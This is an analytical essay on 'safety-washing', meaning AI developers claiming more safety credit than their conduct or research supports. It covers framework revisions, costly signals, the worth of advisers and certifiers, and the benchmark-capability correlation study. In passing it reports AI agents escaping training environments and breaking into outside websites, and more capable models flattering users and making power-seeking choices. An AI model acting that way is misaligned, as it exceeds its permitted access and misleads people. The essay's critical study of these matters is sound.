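# Safety-washing by AI developers: how it is identified, and what advisers have to do with it

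## What safety-washing means and where the term comes from

Safety-washing is the practice of gaining credit for AI safety that a developer's conduct or research does not support. A developer is a company that trains and releases advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. AI safety is the effort to keep these models from causing serious harm through accident or misuse. Critics have applied the term to research papers, products and public promises.

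The word is modeled on "greenwashing". Adam Scholl drew the comparison in a short 2022 post, *Safetywashing*, on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk has long been discussed. His first example was the oil company Chevron, which owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. By his account, Chevron spends little on the preserve but has spent many millions on television advertisements that feature it. Scholl took this from a book hostile to the company and warned that it might be misleading, but he confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist. His other example was the hotel-room sign that asks guests to reuse their towels.

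Scholl guessed that the towel signs do slightly more good than harm, and he was sure that some of the people who put them up sincerely care. So washing can leave the world a little better off, and people can do it in good faith. He did not call either example a fraud, but he suspected that hotels might care less about water if utilities cost less, and that Chevron might care less about butterflies if environmental regulation cost less. He expected the same pattern in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because as the field gained money and prestige, more people would benefit from presenting their projects as helpful to it.

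### From greenwashing to safety-washing

According to *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing* (Seele and Schultz, 2022), the biologist Jay Westerveld coined the word "greenwashing" in 1986 to describe hotels whose signs promoted towel reuse as a way to save the planet's resources, without mentioning that it also cut the hotels' laundry costs.

By 2018 technology critics were using the term "ethics washing", and they worried that ethics was being used to avoid law. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that "ethics" had become an easy substitute for government regulation. He described a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who stressed how ethically the company behaved while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI,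 where companies held 23 of the 52 seats. Metzinger (2019) defined ethics washing as cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He objected that the group's guidelines no longer contained any non-negotiable "red lines". According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, the group had originally asked him and a colleague to draft them.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepted that companies were ethics washing, but argued that critics had grown so used to seeing ethics as a façade that they had begun to make the opposite error of dismissing moral philosophy altogether. The same could happen with safety if people become so suspicious of every safety claim that they stop giving credit for work that helps.

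Scholl may not have been the first to use the word. A reader who had worked in AI ethics in 2018 commented on his post that "safety-washing" was already a familiar term in that field, mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack. Scholl had searched for it before writing and found little. *Beware safety-washing* made the same comparison independently; its author found Scholl's post only after finishing a draft. It was posted in January 2023 on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The post defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that products or practices are safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this is false. One of its examples is a company that builds a safety team, features it in the press and gives it little power. The post also discusses the harm in more detail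 than Scholl's does. People may work for or fund a company they would otherwise have avoided, and a company that can get a reputation for safety with little effort has less reason to do the harder work.

Later in 2023 Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors took up the term in a survey of catastrophic AI risks. They placed it among the failings of organisations, next to weak safety culture, and described it as overstating a commitment to safety by exaggerating how well safety procedures, methods and evaluations work. (Hendrycks also became an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI that summer, which started a separate dispute over whether safety experts should advise developers at all.)

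The term's meaning has continued to widen. In September 2026 a column in a Turkish newspaper, Ekonomim's *Yapay zekâ*, applied "safety-washing" to executives who warn that their own technology is dangerous. It argues that such warnings make a company look responsible, which gives it licence to carry on, and also signal to investors how powerful its product must be. Although a warning of danger is not an obvious safety claim, it implies that the person giving it can be trusted with the danger. When reporters for the Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) asked the two companies what they stood to gain from such warnings, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had called for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models.

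### A claim, a shortfall and credit

These writers disagree about intent. Seele and Schultz treat "machinewashing", their name for the AI version of greenwashing, as a deliberate strategy, while Scholl allows that those doing it may be sincere. The stricter definition is hard for outsiders to apply because they would need to know what people inside the company believed. A more usable definition leaves out intent and has three conditions: the developer claims that something is safe, or that it takes safety seriously; the conduct or research behind the claim falls short of it; and somebody rewards the developer because of the claim, with investment, job applications, business, gentler regulation or goodwill.

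Each part of the definition matters. A company that has poor safeguards but makes no claims about them can be criticised as careless, but it is not safety-washing. A company gains nothing from a claim that nobody believes. The definition also allows for cases like Scholl's towel signs, because a safety measure can do some good and still be safety-washing if the company gets much more credit than the measure deserves.

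In research, safety-washing usually occurs when a developer presents an improvement in general ability as an improvement in safety. Hendrycks and his co-authors gave the example of a method that makes a model reason better. A company could advertise it as bringing the model closer to human values, on the grounds that people prefer correct reasoning, although it mainly makes the model more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in this narrower sense.

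Scholl's own example of safety-washing involves a product. A new company planned to train AI models to operate every API in the world (an API lets one program give instructions to another) and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood it, the company reasoned that the work would involve collecting feedback about people's preferences, and that people often wish AI systems could act more easily in the physical world. He thought the project would probably make things worse. He said he had spoken to nobody at the company and knew its plans only from its website, which is thin evidence for such a charge.

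Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* describes a statement against Anthropic that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit where Hendrycks works, published on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The signatories accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win the confidence of investors, employees and the public while quietly stepping back from its commitments. In particular, they questioned a February 2026 revision that removed Anthropic's commitment to pause development on its own if adequate safety measures were not in place. The Center also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York, which is hard to reconcile with the company's statement to the Associated Press two months earlier about its record of calling for regulation. The signatories include a co-founder of xAI, a competitor, so the charge is worth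 checking against the documents.

### Where developers put their promises

The policy that Anthropic revised is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) explains that these documents share a basic structure. Each sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the developer must apply stated safeguards or halt. Each also commits the developer to testing whether a model has crossed a threshold and states the consequence if it has. Under an invented framework, for example, if a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, the company will not release it until specified protections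 work.

A system card, or model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model on its testing, risks and safeguards. It records what the developer did with that model, so the simplest way to check whether the developer kept its promises is to compare the card with its framework, which sets out what it will do with its models in general. The developer writes both documents, however.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise, made to a government or to everyone, that carries no legal penalty of its own. In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House, among other things, to test their models internally and externally before release. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds. Zhu counts twelve developers that published a framework after the summit.

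Safety frameworks are less voluntary than they used to be. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and, within thirty days of any material modification, to publish the new version with a justification. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. Zhu points out that neither requires a company to list each commitment it changed.

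### Failure, revision and lying

Safety measures can fail even when the developer has been honest about them. The Associated Press reported that in 2026 AI agents from leading companies got out of their training environments and broke into outside websites. Such an incident shows that a safeguard failed, but whether it also shows safety-washing depends on what the developer had claimed about the safeguard beforehand, what it knew from its own tests, and what it continued to claim afterwards.

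Changing a policy is also different from safety-washing, provided that the developer explains the change openly. Frameworks would soon become useless if developers never revised them as they learned. But readers often cannot tell what has changed. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions and checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction. For 64% of the material changes, they would not. The figure was 30% on a looser standard, which required only that the developer mention the commitment or the type of commitment involved. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were more likely to leave a weakening unidentified (70%) than a strengthening (52%).

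Those figures need some caution because one of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, on documents that include Anthropic's own, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. The pattern also does not establish concealment. One explanation Zhu considers is that the people who write the list of changes do not see everything their colleagues altered. That would make the list incomplete, but there is no obvious reason why it would omit weakenings more often than other changes. A second explanation, that organisations let their public image drift away from what they do, predicts this imbalance better, and that drift can also happen without anyone deciding to deceive.

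Developers differ widely in how they disclose revisions. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, while Anthropic has published a redline, a copy with every textual change marked, for each revision of its policy since version 2.2, including the one of February 2026. It is therefore hard to say that Anthropic changed the text "quietly", although a redline doesn't show readers which changes matter. The redline also doesn't rebut the rest of the charge. If investors in November were still giving Anthropic credit for a promise it had dropped in February, that credit no longer had a basis. Neither the statement nor the redline shows whether investors still believed the promise was in place.

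To lie, a speaker must know that a statement is false, but much washing relies on true statements. Chevron does keep butterflies, and a company that shows off its safety team does have one. If there is evidence that a developer knowingly said something false about safety, "lie" is the more accurate word, and the accuser should be ready to prove it.

### The objection that nobody agrees on what safety requires

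Soon after *Beware safety-washing* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected to the analogy behind the term. The commenter argued that anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions or its treatment of animals, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is very hard to say objectively that a developer is doing it wrong. The post had listed, as a form of washing, talk about "safety" that really means making models unbiased and not hateful. The commenter thought such work was highly relevant to safety and feared that the term would be used to attack anyone with a different view of the best approach. The commenter gave the example of a researcher who finds the arguments for human extinction flimsy, works on nearer harms, and honestly calls this AI safety. The post's author conceded the danger but doubted that the right answers on food or climate are as well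 known as the commenter assumed.

People still disagree about what "AI safety" means. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) wrote that the term had come to cover everything from human extinction to the diversity of generated images, and quoted the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asking for separate names for separate problems. Some definitions now include most of this range: the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts harm from system bias as a safety matter alongside accidents and misuse. Research practice is much narrower. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and finds that almost 94% relied on automated measurements of models, about 1% studied people, and 0.4% audited a system. Researchers have documented harm to Black communities mostly through the last two methods. On this view, a developer could meet the field's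 usual standard of proof and still miss a large part of what safety involves.

*Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) argues that the available tools, such as alignment training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), cannot guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe. In their view, the practices that companies built around these tools did more than the tools themselves to make safety claims acceptable. If Spelda and Stritecky are right, any developer that flatly calls its model safe is claiming more than it can know, and a well-founded claim would describe which tests it ran and what they found. Anthropic partly agrees. In a November 2026 paper, reported by Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, it argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in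 real use.

The objection is strong against the accusation that a developer's whole approach to safety is mistaken and therefore a sham. It is much weaker when critics hold a developer to commitments it chose to make and took any credit for. A critic does not need a theory of safe AI to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, published the report by the date it gave, or stopped at the threshold it set.

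A drawback of holding developers to their own words is that it favors those that promise least. A framework that says the developer "may" consult outside experts is almost impossible to break, while one that says it "must" can embarrass the developer within months. A charge about a promise should therefore specify whether the promise was weak from the start or the developer broke it. Often neither can be shown, because the promise was not verifiable: outsiders could not establish from the available evidence whether the developer had kept it. Wagner faced a similar difficulty with ethics commitments in 2018, and proposed judging them partly by features that do not depend on agreement about the right answer. His six criteria include independent outside oversight, openness about why the company took its decisions, and a clear statement of what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law.

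## When a promise or an adviser is evidence of safety

Outsiders learn little from a promise on the day a developer makes it, even if they can check it later, because they don't yet know whether the developer will keep it. Investors, job applicants and regulators often have to decide whether to trust a developer before they can find out. They cannot see how careful it is, so they judge it by public acts such as signing a pledge, letting in an auditor, or naming a respected scientist as an adviser. Economists and political scientists call such acts signals. A signal is informative only if careful and careless developers send it at different rates. If they all sign the same pledge, signing it is no reason to trust one developer more than another.

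Careful developers are hard to identify because careless ones also want to look careful. Theorists use "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker loses nothing by making, whether they are true or false, and "safety is our top priority" is a fair example. The same difficulty arises between states, and *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, notes that war can result when leaders cannot send credible signals.

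A costly signal is an act that would cost a careless developer more than it would cost a careful one. The difference in cost matters more than the amount. Suppose an act earns a developer goodwill worth $10 million. If it costs a careful developer $2 million and a careless one $15 million, only the careful developer will do it. If it costs each of them $8 million, both will do it, and observers will learn nothing. An outside audit can distinguish the two even when the auditor charges everyone the same fee, because a careless developer has more to lose from what the auditor finds.

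### Four kinds of costly signal

In 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in CSET's *Decoding Intentions*. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University.) They described four kinds of costly signal:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that it would be embarrassing to abandon, such as a commitment to test and evaluate AI models.
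- Sunk costs are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as a large investment in facilities for testing AI systems.
- Installment costs fall due in the future. A developer takes them on if it agrees to continuing outside verification of its systems.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can offset them over time, depending on what it does. One example is investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can understand.

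CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will lose something if it backs down. This is looser than requiring the act to be more costly for a careless developer than for a careful one. A rich developer could build a testing facility with no intention of acting on the results, if the publicity was worth more than the building. A promise to test constrains a developer only if somebody would notice a breach. Zhu found that developers don't identify most material changes to their safety frameworks in their own accounts of those changes, which suggests that often nobody would notice. In that case the promise is close to cheap talk. An act is also a much weaker signal when the law requires it. Now that California makes large developers publish a framework, having one is little evidence of safety, although its contents still might be.

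The CSET report's comments on particular companies caused a dispute at OpenAI, where Toner sat on the board. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the report criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" in safety that it may have triggered. It praised Anthropic for initially choosing not to release its chatbot, Claude, and classed that delay as an installment cost. Futurism, citing the New York Times, described an email in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reprimanded Toner and said the paper put the company at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation. Ilya Sutskever, another director, later testified that he had found the paper a strange thing for her to publish.

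In an interview reported by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Toner said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment. Toner also said that the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman, so the paper was at most one of several causes of his firing that November.

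It is hard to say how much credit Anthropic deserved for the delay. A developer loses sales by holding back a finished product, and a careless one would presumably be less willing to do so. But a developer may also hold a product back because it isn't ready, and outsiders would see the same delay. A withheld release can also work as advertising. In April 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for a model it had decided not to release to the public, which publicized both the company's caution and the model's power.

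### How far a signal should move an observer

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how strong a signal is. In an invented group of 200 developers, 100 are careful and 100 are careless, so one picked at random has a 50% chance of being careful. If 95 of the careful developers and 80 of the careless ones sign a pledge, then 95 of the 175 signatories are careful, and a signature raises the chance from 50% to about 54%. If 70 of the careful developers and 10 of the careless ones accept an outside audit, then 70 of the 80 that accept are careful, and accepting an audit raises the chance from 50% to 87.5%.

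The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds after the act = odds before × (rate among careful developers ÷ rate among careless developers)

The ratio is about 1.2 for the pledge and 7 for the audit. Careful developers sign the pledge more often than they accept the audit, but the pledge is still much weaker evidence because most careless developers sign it too. The observer's starting estimate also matters. An observer who initially put the chance that a developer is careful at 20% would raise it to 23% after the pledge and 64% after the audit.

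Only 5 careful developers decline the pledge, compared with 20 careless ones, so a refusal lowers the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to 20%. Declining the audit lowers it to 25%. With these numbers, refusing the pledge is much stronger evidence than signing it, so a pledge that nearly every developer signs can still be useful for identifying the few that refuse.

Refusal is even more damning in an economic theory called "unraveling". *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on how buyers learn about quality, describes how it works. The best seller discloses its quality to stand out from the rest. The second best then has the same reason to disclose, and so on, until buyers can assume that any seller still silent is the worst. In practice, disclosure is often incomplete. Restaurants, for example, did not usually show customers their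 hygiene reports until regulators made them. The theory often fails because it assumes that disclosure is free, sellers know their own quality, quality lies on a single scale, and buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. AI developers fit these assumptions badly, because they do not fully know what their own models can do and the people they deal with disagree about what safety includes. So an unpublished test result is some evidence of a problem, but weaker evidence than the theory implies.

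If ten pledges each had the rates above and were independent, signing all ten would raise the chance from 50% to about 85%. But the careless developers that sign one pledge are probably the same ones that sign the others. If every developer that signs one signs all ten, the ten signatures are no stronger evidence than one, and the chance stays at 54%.

A good signal can also become less informative over time. Once investors reward audited developers, careless ones have more reason to accept an audit, especially if they can choose a lenient auditor. If 50 of the 100 careless developers in the example accepted an audit instead of 10, an audit would raise the chance that a developer is careful to only 58%.

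### What an adviser's silence is worth

An adviser is an outside person or council that a developer consults on safety but that has no power to decide. The public usually hears nothing from advisers about how the developer behaves, and may take their continued presence as a sign that all is well. How much this silence should reassure anyone depends on the probability v that an adviser would notice if the developer were careless, and the probability s that an adviser who noticed would speak out or leave.

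If the developer is careless, the adviser protests with probability v × s and stays silent with probability 1 − vs. If the developer is careful, there is nothing to notice, so the adviser always stays silent. For an observer who starts with a 50% belief that the developer is careful, silence raises that probability to 1 ÷ (2 − vs). The table shows the results for some invented values.

| Adviser's position | v | s | Chance the developer is careful, given silence |
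|---|---|---|---|
| Sees little, half likely to speak | 0.3 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Sees little, certain to speak | 0.3 | 1.0 | 59% |
| Sees nearly everything, rarely speaks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 52% |
| Sees nearly everything, nearly always speaks | 0.9 | 0.9 | 84% |

Only the product of v and s matters, so an adviser who is strong on one and weak on the other provides little assurance. An adviser who is famous for speaking plainly but sees only a quarterly presentation can raise a sensible observer's confidence in the developer's safety by just a few percentage points.

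Some evidence from OpenAI suggests that both probabilities can be low even for insiders. At the May 2026 trial of Elon Musk's case against the company, Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch through social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Toner had voted to fire Altman, and a competitor brought the case, but if her testimony is right, directors with legal control of the company did not know about a major product launch until it was public. An outside adviser has less power than a director to demand information.

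As for speaking out, Hetzner describes an OpenAI non-disparagement clause, first reported by Vox, under which departing employees would lose their vested equity if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, said he gave up his equity to avoid being bound by it. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in any document. A clause like this can lower s even if the company never enforces it, because people stay quiet rather than risk losing their equity. OpenAI's clause applied to employees, and an adviser's contract may differ.

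An adviser may also have to trade one probability against the other. Dranove and Jin report Lim's finding that stock analysts can have good reason to forecast too favorably, because a company's managers give friendly analysts better information, which makes their forecasts more accurate overall. An adviser to an AI developer could face the same choice. Keeping quiet in public might raise v by keeping the meetings useful, but it would lower s. The adviser might well do more good this way, but the public should then take less comfort from the silence.

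The audience usually knows neither number. Suppose it assumes v and s are both 0.9, while the true values are 0.3 and 0.5. The adviser's silence then raises the audience's belief to 84%, when the true values justify only 54%. The difference of 30 percentage points is unearned credibility, meaning the trust an audience gives a developer because of an adviser, beyond what the adviser's access and freedom to speak justify. This can happen without anyone lying, and the developer may in fact be careful. A developer can close the gap by giving the adviser more access and freedom, or by publishing the terms of the arrangement so that the audience stops assuming too much. A cynical public can also make the opposite error and ignore an adviser who sees everything and would resign over a serious problem.

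Stock investors are a real example of an audience that trusted too much. Michaely and Womack, whose work Dranove and Jin also summarise, compared "buy" recommendations from analysts whose firm was underwriting a company's shares with similar recommendations from analysts who had no such tie. The shares that the tied analysts recommended did significantly worse. Investors had not fully allowed for the bias, even though they had money at stake and could have looked up the conflict of interest.

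Appointing a whole council helps less than its size suggests. If five advisers each have v = 0.3 and s = 0.5 and look into the developer separately, the silence of all five raises the chance from 50% to about 69%. If they all depend on the same briefing, they will notice or miss a problem together, and their silence raises the chance to just under 59%.

### When the developer pays the certifier

An external evaluator tests a developer's models or checks its safety claims. It reports a result, which seems to avoid the problem of silence, but the developer often chooses the evaluator and sometimes pays it. Economists have studied certifiers in this position for decades, and their results are not very encouraging.

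*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that learns a seller's quality and then decides how much to tell buyers. In a range of settings, a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard. It can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) gives an extreme version in which the certificate contains no information. In its running example, each seller's product has some chance between 0 and 1 of being good, and the average chance is one half. Buyers who know only the average will pay 0.25 for the product. A certifier then offers a meaningless certificate for 0.25. Buyers assume that any seller without one has a worthless product, and every seller except the very worst buys one only to avoid that assumption. Buyers still know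 only that the certified products are average, so they still pay 0.25, all of which goes to the certifier. No seller is better off than before, and some are worse off.

Celik and Strausz then distinguish between revealing what a seller already knows and running tests to find out something new. In their model, a monopoly certifier reveals everything the seller knows but does too little informative testing, and in the running example it does none. If it gave low-quality sellers more informative tests, high-quality sellers would be tempted to buy the cheaper contracts meant for low-quality sellers, because a good product is likely to pass. To prevent this, the certifier would have to charge high-quality sellers less. The result is worrying for AI because so much of what matters about a model's dangers is unknown even to its developer, and an evaluator that only confirms what the developer believes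 won't discover it.

Real certifiers often disclose less than they know. *Coarse Grades* points out that Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, gives a pass or fail and usually keeps the exact results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its actual energy use. An evaluation done with a developer's consent is more like the voluntary label.

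Competition among certifiers is one proposed remedy, and in Lizzeri's model it can lead to full disclosure, but the evidence from credit ratings is less hopeful. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Dranove and Jin cite a study by Becker and Milbourn, which found that as Fitch gained market share, ratings became more favorable to issuers and less informative. Even when the agencies are honest, the published ratings can be biased if an issuer asks several agencies and publishes only the best rating. An AI developer could similarly hire several evaluators and publish only the most favorable result.

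Concern for reputation does not reliably fix this either, because a certifier's clients may want it to be known for leniency. Some garages that tested car emissions passed failing cars to win repeat business, and many local motor vehicle departments responded by anonymously sending in cars to check the garages. Government inspectors have less financial reason to be lenient, but they can still miss violations. Feinstein studied more than 1,000 inspections of American nuclear plants and found that inspectors differed considerably in how likely they were to detect a violation. Detection rates rose sharply after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which suggests that inspectors had been missing violations before it.

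These models assume that the certifier maximises profit, so they apply less directly to a charity or university group that tests AI models for free. But such a group may still depend on the developer for access, and losing that access could matter to it as much as losing a fee would to a commercial certifier.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Nobody knows the real rates. Estimating them would require sorting developers into careful and careless by an independent standard, then counting how many of each signed, accepted or refused. There are too few leading developers for that, and people disagree about the standard. A developer may also be careful about biological weapons and careless about the security of its own systems. The numbers are therefore useful for comparing signals and for working out what someone must believe to find a signal impressive, but not for estimating the probability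 that any actual company is safe.

The model of silence also assumes that advisers never raise false alarms. If an adviser to a careful developer instead protests by mistake 10% of the time, silence from the well-placed adviser, with v and s both at 0.9, raises the chance that the developer is careful to 83% instead of 84%. False alarms have a larger effect on what can be inferred from a protest. A protest would otherwise prove that the developer is careless, but now one from the well-placed adviser leaves an 11% chance that the developer is careful, and one from the adviser with v = 0.3 and s = 0.5 leaves a 40% chance. A developer that dismisses a critic as badly informed may therefore have a valid reason, but it is partly responsible for the problem if it kept the critic badly informed.

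An adviser or certifier may change what a developer does as well as reveal it. In the model in *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001), a certifier gives the seller a stronger incentive to provide good quality, though quality stays lower than it would be if buyers knew everything. Something similar happened after Los Angeles County made restaurants post hygiene grades in 1998. According to the research that Dranove and Jin review, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%, largely because restaurants and home cooks became cleaner. By the same reasoning, an adviser who quietly persuades a developer to fix a fault has made the developer safer, although the public cannot tell this adviser from one who noticed nothing. Scrutiny can also misdirect effort. When the American government began publishing some of its quality measures for nursing homes,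 the published measures did not improve significantly and the unpublished ones got worse.

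## Testing safety claims by measurement

Outsiders can test some safety claims directly rather than guess how careful a developer is from its pledges or advisers. When a developer cites a high score on a safety test, researchers can check what the test measures. Testers can check a claim that a product protects children by opening an account and seeing how the product behaves.

### Giving each model one capability score

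Developers often support safety claims with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. *Safetywashing* investigates whether models score higher on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. If so, a developer could train a bigger model, do no safety work and still report progress on safety. The paper examines 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't been trained further to work as chatbots.

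They began by collecting each model's results on twelve benchmarks of general ability, covering such things as mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. To put the results on one scale, they subtracted each benchmark's average across the models and divided by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the twelve results on which the models differ most. If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled results and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, then:

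capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others, so a single score per model accounted for 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models. The chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

The researchers set up the scoring of each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the safety and capability scores, which measures how similarly the two rank the models. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order.

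An invented example with five models shows the calculation. Rank 1 is the lowest score.

| Model | Capability score | Capability rank | "Safety" test | Safety rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 1 | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 52% | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 71% | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 78% | 5 | 1 |
| E | 3 | 5 | 66% | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 6. For n models without ties, the formula is:

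rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here it gives 1 − 36 ÷ 120 = 0.7, or 70%.

As an example of a high correlation, the researchers cite the 81.5% between scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams. Their own capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They call anything below 40% low. At 70%, the invented "safety" test tracks capabilities about as closely as the capability benchmarks track one another. If a developer replaced model A with model B and advertised the 12-point gain as the result of its safety work, the test would be weak evidence for that claim.

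### Which benchmarks track capability

The paper's main results for language models cover twenty measures, counting the three subjects in the weapons benchmark WMDP as one. Ten had correlations above 40%, and nine of those were above 60%. The table shows a selection for chat models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
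| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated text designed to defeat safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
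| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The negative figures mean that more capable models tended to do worse, flattering users more and knowing more that could help someone build a weapon. A developer that cites better truthfulness scores as proof that its new model is safer overall may therefore be leaving out risks that also grew.

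The researchers also correlated the safety results with the amount of computation used in training, for the 21 chat models where they had an estimate. The correlations barely changed for the benchmarks at the top of the table.

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to how closely its scores correlate with general capabilities. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one version in which the text doesn't contain the answer, so an unbiased model should say that it can't tell. Scores on that version had a correlation of −37.3% with capabilities. In the other version the text does contain the answer, which makes it largely a reading test, and the correlation was 76.8%. According to *Safetywashing*, Google DeepMind has reported the reading version as a safety metric, although BBQ's creators presented it only as a comparison. This mislabels the score, but it isn't evidence that anyone at Google meant to mislead.

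The clearest case is calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident, while another is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds a calibration error to a second term, p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. The first model scores 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the first looks better calibrated only because it is right more often. Across the chat models, Brier scores on a broad exam-style benchmark had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that keeps only the calibration error had a 20.1% correlation.

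The paper suggests three ways safety-washing arises in research. People tend to count anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety work. Companies present capability gains as safety gains for public relations, especially when regulators or the public are paying attention. Researchers also describe ordinary capability work as safety work to win grants. These explanations are plausible, but the correlations don't test them and would be the same if nobody had such motives.

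The researchers' main recommendation is that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability. They also want new benchmarks designed to have low correlations, and they ask developers to claim a safety improvement only when it exceeds what greater capability alone would have brought. Testing the same model before and after a safety technique would be easier, and it holds most of the model's capability fixed. The researchers agree that this works but doubt that people will keep doing it. Earlier work on how well image models handle corrupted pictures had measures that controlled for capability, but later studies gradually stopped using them.

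### How much a high correlation proves

A property can improve with capability and still matter for safety. If a nurse asks a chatbot about a dose, a model that makes fewer factual errors is safer to use, whatever caused the improvement. The paper responds that scarce safety researchers should work on problems that bigger models won't solve by themselves. That is sensible advice about research, but the improvement is still real. A developer whose model scores higher on TruthfulQA can fairly say that the model repeats fewer misconceptions, but it needs other evidence to credit its safety team for the improvement.

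Spending on safety is unlikely to be the main explanation for the correlations with capability on QuALITY, ETHICS and TruthfulQA. Developers with large budgets may train more capable models and also spend more on safety, which would produce a correlation even if capability did nothing for safety. But the base models, which have had little or no safety training, still had correlations of 90.5%, 70.3% and 69.7% on those benchmarks, respectively.

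The choice of models is a more serious problem. In the invented example, removing the two weakest models leaves C, D and E, and the correlation changes from 70% to −50%. A sample that ranges from tiny to large models will tend to show a strong correlation with capability, even if the leading models' scores differ for other reasons. In the paper's data, the unanswerable version of BBQ had a correlation of 31% among base models and −37% among chat models. For CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, the correlation was −32% among base models and 29% among chat models. The researchers say that their findings do not change markedly between the two groups, which is true of the highest correlations but not of these.

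Twenty-six models is also a small sample. At the usual 95% confidence level, a measured correlation of 40% could reflect a true value from about 0% to 70%, and one of 80% could reflect a true value from about 55% to 90%. The uncertainty is larger still because eight of the 26 are different sizes of the same Qwen model, so the models are not independent. The results near 80% are reliable enough to act on, but the data can't reliably separate correlations just above the 40% line from those just below it.

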